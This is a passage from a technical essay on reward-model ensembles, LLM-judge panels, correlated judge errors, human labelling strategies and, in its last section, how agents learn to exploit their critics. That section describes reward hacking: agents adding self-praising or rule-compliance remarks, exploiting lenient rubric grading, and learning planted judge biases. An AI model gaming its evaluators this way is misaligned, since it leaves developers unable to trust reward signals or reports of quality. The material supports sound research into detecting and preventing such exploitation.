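The mean ranks the disputed attempt higher, and the other two rules rank it lower. The lower ranking is right if the dissenting critic detected a false promise that the others missed, but if it misread the conversation, the minimum lets one critic's error push a good attempt down the ranking. The penalty is a compromise between the mean and the minimum, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0.5 the disputed attempt scores 0.54 and ranks first, as it does under the mean.

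All three rules require comparable scores. A reward model trained on human comparisons learns only which answer to a prompt is better, so all its scores for that prompt can shift by any constant without changing the ranking. The minimum might then just be the score from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by training their reward models to keep scores centred near zero.

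### Mistakes that all the reward models share

Coste and colleagues tested the rules against overoptimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. They then trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, changing only the random seed. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among people.

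When the ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, final quality was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single small reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher with the reversed preferences. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation in this selection, but the mean did not with the reversed preferences. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

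Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members were each pretrained with a different seed. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the chosen answer above the untuned model's answer 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when an ensemble with separate pretraining did.

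The critics shared weaknesses even when they were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every critic in the ensemble rewarded these habits. If all the critics give a padded answer 0.9, the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean are all 0.9.

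Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the model towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The reward models then disagree little where a warning would be most useful. Later methods, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, made ensembles need less computation by sharing most of the network among the members or averaging their weights. These methods probably don't help with shared errors, because members with more in common are less likely to make different errors.

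### Nine judges worth two votes

These experiments used small reward models from 2023. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether the errors of larger language models from different companies are more independent. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the models decided whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two explanations of a situation. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, with labels from 100 people per item, and counted the most common label as correct.

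On MNLI, the mean correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of two judges was 0.391. The effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the judges' average error. Nine judges average out their errors about as well as 2.18 independent judges would. They would count as nine votes if the correlation were zero and as one vote if it were 1. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the count above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already count as 1.96 votes.

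Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the benchmark supplies the correct choice.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine judges (% correct) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge (% correct) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted majority with independent errors (% correct) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

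The panel tied with the best judge on MNLI and lost to it by 2.5 to 6.5 points elsewhere. Kohli used the same labels to identify the best judge and to grade it. With 1,000 items, luck is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point lead, but a developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best.

The prediction in the last row comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rate but the judges err independently. The simulation accounts for an item's difficulty by using how much people disagreed about it. An item can also be hard for models even when people agree on it, so difficulty may still explain part of the gap. Human labels are not fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, still about twice as many as the nine models provide.

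### Unanimous verdicts and weighted votes

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 90.9 per cent of these unanimous verdicts were correct. On the other items, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore informative, but much less so than if the judges made independent errors. A unanimous verdict would then be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, instead of once in 11. A developer who kept only the unanimous verdicts would discard about two-thirds of the items and still keep 29 wrong verdicts.

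Some of these errors are debatable. Every judge disagreed with the most common human label on 51 items, and 36 of those items were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most with each other. On average, about 35 per cent of people chose the panel's answer on the 51 items.

Weighted voting hardly helped. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the MNLI result from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7 per cent. On AlphaNLI, the same method raised the result from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent. This closed about 11 per cent of the gap to the independent prediction, the most that any stable method closed on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised the result by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI. No choice of weights could have produced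 the right answer on the 51 items that every judge got wrong.

Larger panels and newer models show the same pattern. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the three text datasets and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Their other measures, which compare the panel's votes with the full spread of human labels, give between 2.3 and 6.5. The count depends on what the panel is meant to reproduce, but it is far below 32 on every measure.

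Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The three models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Taking their majority vote raised accuracy only slightly, to 93.3 per cent.

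Correlated votes also distort comparisons between agents. If ten judges each evaluate 100 tasks, the developer has at most 100 independent observations, not 1,000. In one set of simulated comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for a test that treated each pair of answers as one observation.

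### Panels that beat their members

The best-known evidence for panels is older. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models called PoLL. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with people as Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
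|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at about one-eighth to one-seventh of the cost. GPT-4's weak result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

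Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that the PoLL paper compared its panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. However, Verga and colleagues list every member's results, and their panel beat its best member on two of the three datasets, though only by 0.014 and 0.004. On the third, HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In both studies, a panel was a safe choice for a developer who didn't know which judge was best, but it rarely did much better than the best one.

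Panels can also reduce the biases of individual models. Verga and colleagues found that individual judges tended to overrate their own model's answers. The gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less across the graded models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 when GPT-3.5 was the only judge.

A panel with few effective votes can still outperform each of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, reports only about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Whether a panel beats its best judge depends on how similar the members are in accuracy, as well as on how correlated their errors are. If one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 92.8 per cent of the time. If the two others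 are right only 70 per cent of the time, the vote is right 86.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone.

### Eight readings by one model

Averaging several scores from a single model is a cheaper alternative to a panel. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), Lail and Markham of Composo AI had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each RewardBench 2 prompt on a scale of 1 to 10. The correct answer got the highest score 71.7 per cent of the time when the model scored each answer once, and 81.5 per cent of the time when eight scores were averaged, at five times the cost. About 70 per cent of the gain came from the first three scores.

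Much of this improvement may come from breaking ties. The study counts a tie for first place as an error, and the share of ties fell from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent. If every tie had been broken at random, with half of the choices correct, the result would have risen only from about 82 to 84 per cent. The finer scores therefore don't show that the model has become much better at recognising good answers, and Lail and Markham describe the effect as "noise control, not new judgment". Finer scores are still useful in group-relative training.

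To see what averaging can remove, write the score that model $i$ gives on reading $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = q + c + d_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $q$ is the attempt's true quality, $c$ an error common to all the models, $d_i$ an error particular to model $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random variation between readings. Averaging eight independent readings by one model cuts the variance of the last term to an eighth and leaves both $c$ and $d_i$ unchanged. Averaging over different models also reduces the influence of $d_i$. Neither method reduces $c$.

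Suppose a judge scores a false refund promise at 8 out of 10 on average when it deserves 4, and single scores typically vary by 1.5 points. Averaging eight scores reduces the variation to about 0.5 points, but the result is still centred on 8, four points too high.

### Making the critics' errors less alike

The judges in the nine-judge study read short texts or pairs of answers, not agent trajectories, so 2.18 is not an estimate for judges of a long rebooking conversation. Errors could be more correlated in such a conversation, because all the judges read the same persuasive final message and lack the same evidence. They could also be less correlated, since judges may overlook different details in a long record. In the phone-agent study described earlier, for example, two judges tended to make opposite mistakes.

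Superficial changes to the prompt do little to make judges' errors more independent. Rewording Kohli's prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the count to 1.94. Li and colleagues found that reordering the options changed some of the judges' answers, but the changed answers were still more alike than they would have been if the changes had been independent.

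Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between frontier models and small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three strongest models alone did better, at 93.3 per cent, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

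A developer can choose panel members for both accuracy and variety. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. Li and colleagues chose and evaluated the panels on the same items, so some of this small gain may be luck.

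Critics that read the same evidence can make the same errors, even when they use different models. Giving them different evidence can reduce these shared errors. A false message can mislead every critic that reads only that message, but it is less likely to mislead one that also sees the reservation record.

An executed check, such as a database query, goes further because it doesn't depend on the message. Its faults, such as a wrong target, are mostly unrelated to what misleads a language model. But if the developer builds the query from a faulty answer key and also gives that key to the judge as a reference, both can reject the same correct attempt. The advantage of adding an executed check is plausible, but the panel studies above don't measure it because they compare models with other models.

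A second critic adds less the more its errors correlate with the first critic's. Suppose two critics each accept 30 per cent of failed attempts, and an attempt passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 9 per cent of failed attempts pass. If their errors on failed attempts have a correlation of 0.39, about 17 per cent pass, and if the correlation is 1, 30 per cent pass, the same as with one critic.

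A developer can check whether two critics' errors are independent using the labelled trajectories already collected to measure each critic. If each critic accepts 60 of 200 failed attempts and their errors are independent, both will accept about 18 of the same attempts. If both accept the same 45, the second critic catches only a quarter of the first one's false passes. The developer should make the same comparison on successful attempts, where requiring both critics to accept adds false fails. The developer can also send disagreements to a person, but that person would not see the 45 false passes the critics share.

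## Where occasional human input helps

People can review only a small share of the attempts in a training run, so developers have to choose how to use reviewers' time. Some of that time goes to measuring the critics' error rates. Human labels can also correct an agent's overall score, settle cases that a critic can't judge reliably, or fill the largest gaps in what a critic has learned. Users also evaluate an agent without being asked, whenever they accept or reject its work.

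### Correcting a pass rate

On the hard tasks, the example judge accepts 36 per cent of attempts, although only 10 per cent succeed. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true figure. With the true-pass rate $r$, the false-pass rate $f$ and $J = r - f$ as before, the judge accepts a share $o = f + pJ$ of attempts when a share $p$ succeed. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{o - f}{J} = \frac{0.36 - 0.30}{0.60} = 0.10$$

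The corrected success rate depends heavily on $f$, which the developer must estimate from human labels. If the estimate of $f$ is 0.35 instead of 0.30, the corrected rate falls to about 2 per cent, and if it is 0.25, the rate rises to about 17 per cent. With 100 labelled failures, the standard error of $f$ is about 4.6 points. The correction multiplies this by $(1-p)/J = 1.5$, so the standard error of the success rate is about 7 points. Labelling 100 random attempts and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 3 points.

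The formula is therefore most useful when the developer already has labels from validating the judge. Those labels can come from tasks with a different success rate, as long as $r$ and $f$ are the same on the new tasks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of the success rate. It also has an extension for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output, so one pair of error rates doesn't have to fit all of an agent's work.

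Another method combines new labels with the judge's verdicts. It takes the judge's average over all attempts and adds the average difference between human labels and verdicts on a labelled sample. Suppose the judge accepts 36 per cent of all attempts. If a reviewer finds 10 successes in a random sample of 100 attempts and the judge accepts 36 of the same 100, the difference is −26 points and the estimate is 36 − 26 = 10 per cent. For the example judge, this estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, again worse than using the labels alone. Averaging it with the labels-only estimate, with a weight of 0.23 on the one that uses the judge, reduces the standard error to 2.8 points.

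### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method of this kind can do better than this optimal mixture. If the judge's verdicts have correlation ρ with the true labels, each label used with the judge is worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without it. For the example judge on the hard tasks, ρ² is 0.14, so 86 labels with the judge are worth at most 100 without it. On tasks where half the attempts succeed, the same judge could save up to about 38 per cent of the labels.

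The main theorem applies when the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so even an unlimited number of verdicts can at most halve the number of labels needed. The judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails, so measuring the judge's mistakes takes a similar number of labels to measuring the model's failures directly.

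The theorem doesn't cover the example judge on the hard tasks, because the judge is right 72 per cent of the time and the agent succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The stricter general bound applies instead. Larger savings are possible when checking the work is much easier than doing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chat, judges with pass-or-fail verdicts could save more than half the labels only when leading models of the time evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

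The correction also has to be measured again for each agent, because a judge's bias depends on which agent it evaluates. When the judge has the wrong answer to a question, it marks down a strong model that answers correctly. In one of the experiments, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for a test on which it had scored 79 per cent, and the resulting ranking put the ten best models badly out of order.

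None of these corrections fixes individual rewards. They can establish that about 10 per cent of attempts succeeded, but they can't identify which 90 of the 360 accepted attempts those were, and training requires that information. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* presents a method for adjusting individual ratings by modelling how a judge's scores deviate from people's according to measurable features. The method could lower the scores of long answers if the judge overrates length, but it would be much harder for it to correct the score of a false refund promise that looks just like a true one.

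### Asking for a second opinion

A developer can send the cases where a critic is uncertain to a better critic, instead of sampling attempts at random. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fast reward model that compares two answers and a slower judge, DeepSeek-R1. The reward model estimates its uncertainty $u$, which increases as a pair of answers becomes less like its training examples. The system uses DeepSeek-R1's judgment if $u$ is above a threshold and the reward model's score otherwise.

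By design, the rule excludes close calls between familiar answers, because a stronger judge can do little to settle them when people disagree about which is better. A stronger judge is more likely to help with a pair that is unfamiliar to the reward model.

The table shows how often the system picked the better answer on two benchmarks. The random and uncertainty-based rules sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

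| Benchmark (share of pairs sent) | Reward model alone (%) | Random pairs sent (%) | Uncertain pairs sent (%) | All pairs sent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5%) | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench (44.1%) | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, the uncertainty rule achieved most of the possible improvement with less than half of the calls. The benefit in training was smaller. A model trained with the rule sending 18.3 per cent of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.8 per cent on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Random routing at a similar rate gave 28.5 per cent, and the reward model alone gave 28.1 per cent. Differences of one or two points may be noise, because randomly routing 6.4 per cent of comparisons gave 26.5 per cent, less than the reward model alone, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the more accurate judge.

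In these experiments the second opinion always came from a model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same rule could send the most uncertain cases to people, whose answers could become new training examples for the reward model.

### Deciding when a judge can be trusted alone

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to set the confidence threshold for a judge that compares two answers. The method estimates confidence by prompting the judge up to five times, each time with a different set of example preferences, to simulate several annotators. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

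The developer chooses how often the judge may disagree with people, for example 10 per cent of the time, and collects about 500 human-labelled comparisons. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each level, it calculates an upper limit on the judge's true disagreement rate, allowing for chance, and it stops before this limit exceeds 10 per cent. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 300 comparisons above the threshold, the upper limit is about 9 per cent and the threshold can go lower. With 25 disagreements, the observed rate is 8.3 per cent, but the upper limit is almost 11 per cent, so the procedure stops.

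Several judges can work in sequence, with a small model deciding the cases it is confident about and passing the others to a larger model. In the experiments, the system left a case undecided if even GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of three judges, lacked confidence. A developer could send those cases to human reviewers.

With a target of 90 per cent agreement on pairs of summaries, the system decided 55.7 per cent of cases. It met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 repetitions with different calibration labels, in line with its 90 per cent guarantee. GPT-4-turbo, using a threshold that met the target on the calibration labels without allowing for chance, decided about as many cases but met the target in only 47.5 per cent of repetitions.

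The human workload could still be large, since people would have to judge about 4,400 of every 10,000 pairs if they handled the undecided summaries. These cases are also harder for people, so a single reviewer's verdict on them is less reliable. In a similar experiment with chat answers, an average of 81.5 per cent of annotators chose the majority answer on undecided cases, compared with 90.2 per cent on the others.

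The guarantee requires calibration examples that resemble the cases the judge will later evaluate. It held when the answers came from models absent from the calibration set, but those models had not been trained to get favorable verdicts from the judge. The threshold search also assumes that the judge disagrees with people more often as its confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that this may not hold in practice and proposes training a separate confidence estimator.

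### Confident errors and random audits

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over the cases the judge decides. With a 90 per cent target, one in ten of those verdicts can be wrong, and all the errors can involve the same shortcut. If the judge is confident in its verdicts when that shortcut appears, the escalation rule never sends those cases to a person.

Asking a human to review only the cases on which a panel disagrees has the same weakness, because the reviewer never sees a unanimous wrong verdict. Such errors can follow a pattern. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51 per cent of the wrong answers reported a contradiction, although contradictions made up 16.5 per cent of the correct labels.

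A developer can catch errors the critic is confident about by having people audit a random sample of attempts, regardless of the critic's confidence. For example, the shortcut that accounts for 5 per cent of failures gets past the example judge 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts on the hard tasks, the judge accepts 360, and about 43 of those use the shortcut. If the judge is confident about all 43, escalation catches none of them. A random sample of 25 accepted attempts would include three that use the shortcut on average, and would miss it only about 4 per cent of the time.

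Rare shortcuts need larger audits. If a shortcut makes up 1 per cent of accepted attempts, a person has to audit about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The developer should also calculate error rates separately for audited and escalated cases, because escalated cases are harder than average and would make the critic look worse than it is.

### Choosing what to ask

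A person's answer is most useful when it resolves the critic's uncertainty. In active preference learning, the system chooses the question whose answer is expected to most reduce its uncertainty about what the person wants. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to robot arms, which learn a task from demonstrations and then ask people to choose between two movements.

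For example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person consistently keeps the cup away from a laptop but carries it at varying distances from a bystander. The robot's software sorts the task's features into three groups, based on how consistently the person handled them and on a language model's judgment of their relevance. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, treats an apple on the table as irrelevant, and marks the importance of distance from the bystander as unknown.

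The software represents the person's preferences as a list of weights $w$, one for each feature. For each possible question $Q$, it calculates the expected information gain

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(w \mid q, Q)\right]$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty about the weights and $q$ is the person's answer. The robot asks the question with the largest gain, which here shows two movements that differ in their distance from the bystander. It also tells the person to concentrate on that distance.

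In simulation, using the demonstrations this way did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when there were few questions. In a study with people, both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

The same idea could help a critic of the rebooking agent. Asking whether the right flight is better than the wrong one teaches the critic almost nothing, because the answer is obvious. Comparing a curt message that gives an exact refund date with a friendly one that gives no date could show how the airline weighs tone against detail. But if the airline doesn't care which of two wordings the agent uses, its answer is unpredictable only because it is random, and the critic learns nothing from it.

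The evidence comes from robot arms with a short list of known features, and a conversation is much harder to describe with such a list. The method also can't ask about a feature that is missing from the list. Telling people what to focus on makes this worse, since they may then ignore a problem the designers didn't anticipate. Occasionally asking an open question as well, such as what else was wrong with an attempt, would help.

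### Learning from people at work

Programmers who use a coding agent react to its work in almost every message. They may write "no, revert it", rephrase a request that the agent misunderstood, or move on to the next task. *The Verification Horizon* describes a dataset of such reactions, which the Qwen Team collected from senior software engineers at its own company. It contains 125,528 sessions with 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the agent's full response.

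Qwen-Plus, a language model, read the sessions and labelled each reaction as positive, neutral or negative. Its instructions were to quote evidence from the user's words, choose neutral when in doubt, and record separately whether the criticism was fair. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the labels were neutral, 20.0 per cent were negative and only 3.5 per cent were positive, because satisfied users mostly just carried on.

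The team decided against training a reward model on these labels, because an agent could learn to exploit differences between the model's rewards and what users want. Instead, it trained the agent directly on the sessions using a method called Span-KTO, which raises the probability of responses that users approved, lowers that of responses they rejected, and trains the agent to imitate the neutral ones.

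On Aone-bench, a private benchmark of software engineering tasks, the agent solved 28.1 per cent of tasks after this training, compared with 14.8 per cent for an agent trained simply to imitate all the responses. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding figures were 59.8 and 54.2 per cent. The comparison uses the best checkpoint from each training run, which may inflate the scores somewhat, and outsiders can't check the private benchmark.

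Rejected responses still contained useful material, since a response that ends in a mistake may include many sensible steps. In a simpler method that only changed how strongly the agent imitated each response, leaving out the rejected ones lowered the average on three public benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent. Reducing their weight by a fifth, while slightly increasing that of approved responses, raised it to 44.4 per cent.

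The data comes from a narrow group of people. Senior engineers can recognise a bad design or a pointless test, but beginners might accept both. The sessions don't include customers outside the company or people who never adopted the agent. Someone harmed by the agent's work, such as the companion whose ticket it cancelled, would not be in the conversation.

Users also react only to what they notice during the session, so they may give a neutral or even positive label to work with a security flaw that surfaces months later. Passengers would notice fewer mistakes than engineers because they can't inspect the airline's database. They might also reward the agent for breaking the rules in their favour, for example by making a free change that the fare doesn't allow.

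### When the human label is wrong

All these methods treat a person's verdict as the standard, but people differ in expertise and attention. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, include this in the model that learns from preferences. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma\,(r_a - r_b)}}$$

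where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the true rewards and σ describes the person's reliability. If $a$ is better by one point, a person with σ = 2 chooses it 88 per cent of the time. A person with σ = 0 guesses, and one with a negative σ tends to choose the worse answer. The method estimates σ from information about the person while it learns the rewards, so that unreliable labels count for less.

This helps with careless labels, but it assumes that everyone is looking for the same best answer. A passenger and an airline may disagree about a free change because they want different things. Treating one of them as less reliable would hide a decision that the developer has to make. A different group of people can also change the results. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks that relies on expert evaluators, acknowledges that another group would produce different numbers and that the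 original experts become unavailable over time.

A reviewer's fatigue can matter as much as their expertise. Suppose a reviewer approves every success, but also approves 5 per cent of failures when fresh and 15 per cent when tired. On tasks where one attempt in ten succeeds, the share of approvals that are wrong rises from 31 to 57 per cent. A developer can monitor this by mixing attempts with known outcomes into the queue and comparing the reviewer's early and late verdicts on them.

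Some work is too long or too technical for a reviewer to check by reading it, even with access to the final database. Reviewers can also run tests, but if they are still right less often than the agent, their labels can't be treated as ground truth. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit then applies to human labellers as well as models.

When expert labels are scarce, developers sometimes train or prompt a model to imitate the experts and label the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. On those 39, a judge's agreement is therefore measured against another model. If both models overlook the same faults, the judge can score well and still miss what an expert would have caught.

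## How agents learn to exploit their critics

Random critic errors mostly slow training, as long as J stays positive. Systematic errors do more harm because an agent can learn to trigger them. Developers rarely notice this as it happens, since the reward rises whether the agent is improving or exploiting the critic's errors. Several experiments from 2026 revealed the difference by tracking a second measure of quality that was not used in training.

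### From a rare accident to a habit

An agent doesn't need to plan an exploit. Suppose one rebooking attempt in a thousand happens to end with a remark that the agent followed every rule, and the judge gives such attempts 0.5 more reward on average. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a constant factor:

$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = e^{\eta\Delta}\,\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}$$

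Here $x$ is the share of attempts with the remark, Δ the extra reward and η the strength of an update. With Δ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the remark appears in 1 per cent of attempts after 46 rounds, in 10 per cent after 94 and in 90 per cent after 182. At round 46 the remark has raised the average reward by less than 0.005, and a developer who reads 50 random attempts has a 60 per cent chance of not seeing it.

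Exploits also carry over between tasks more easily than correct work does. An airline agent has to find a different flight for each passenger, but it can use the same closing remark to raise the critic's score in every conversation, so updates from thousands of tasks can all reinforce that remark.

An exploit has to occur at least once before training can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* explores ways to estimate the probability of exploits that are too rare to observe. If an exploit had a constant probability of one in 100 million per attempt, a run of 800,000 attempts would have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Such probabilities are hard to estimate in practice because many different texts can carry out the same exploit.

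Models also differ in how readily they learn exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In supervised training, exploiting spread across problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen models. Most published experiments on critic errors use Qwen models, so they may underestimate how readily other models learn to exploit those errors.

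### A misapplied rubric and an incomplete one

A judge with a rubric can reward bad work by crediting a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or by correctly applying a rubric that omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, grading its answers. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

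| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training (%) | New credits rejected by the panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

A rising share could mean the judge made more mistakes or the model had fewer real improvements left to make. Either way, the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, reaching 0.316.

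The weak judge made ordinary mistakes. Of all the wrong credits from both judges, 36.0 per cent went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 34.6 per cent to points the answer merely implied, and 29.4 per cent to related but different points. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. The model seems to have drifted towards answers that benefit from careless grading, without finding any single trick.

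The second comparison tested the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

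Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the way the rubrics distribute points explains this. About 90 per cent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent on errors or other things it should avoid. A rebooking rubric with this balance would give points for mentioning refunds, baggage and fare rules, but deduct few for a wrong refund date. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

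They also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. Within each run, this gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it probably can't show what the rubric omits.

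### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which errors the agent will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this uncertainty by planting errors themselves. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature:

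$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The researchers tried four features: particular words, a pious tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each one on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
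|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

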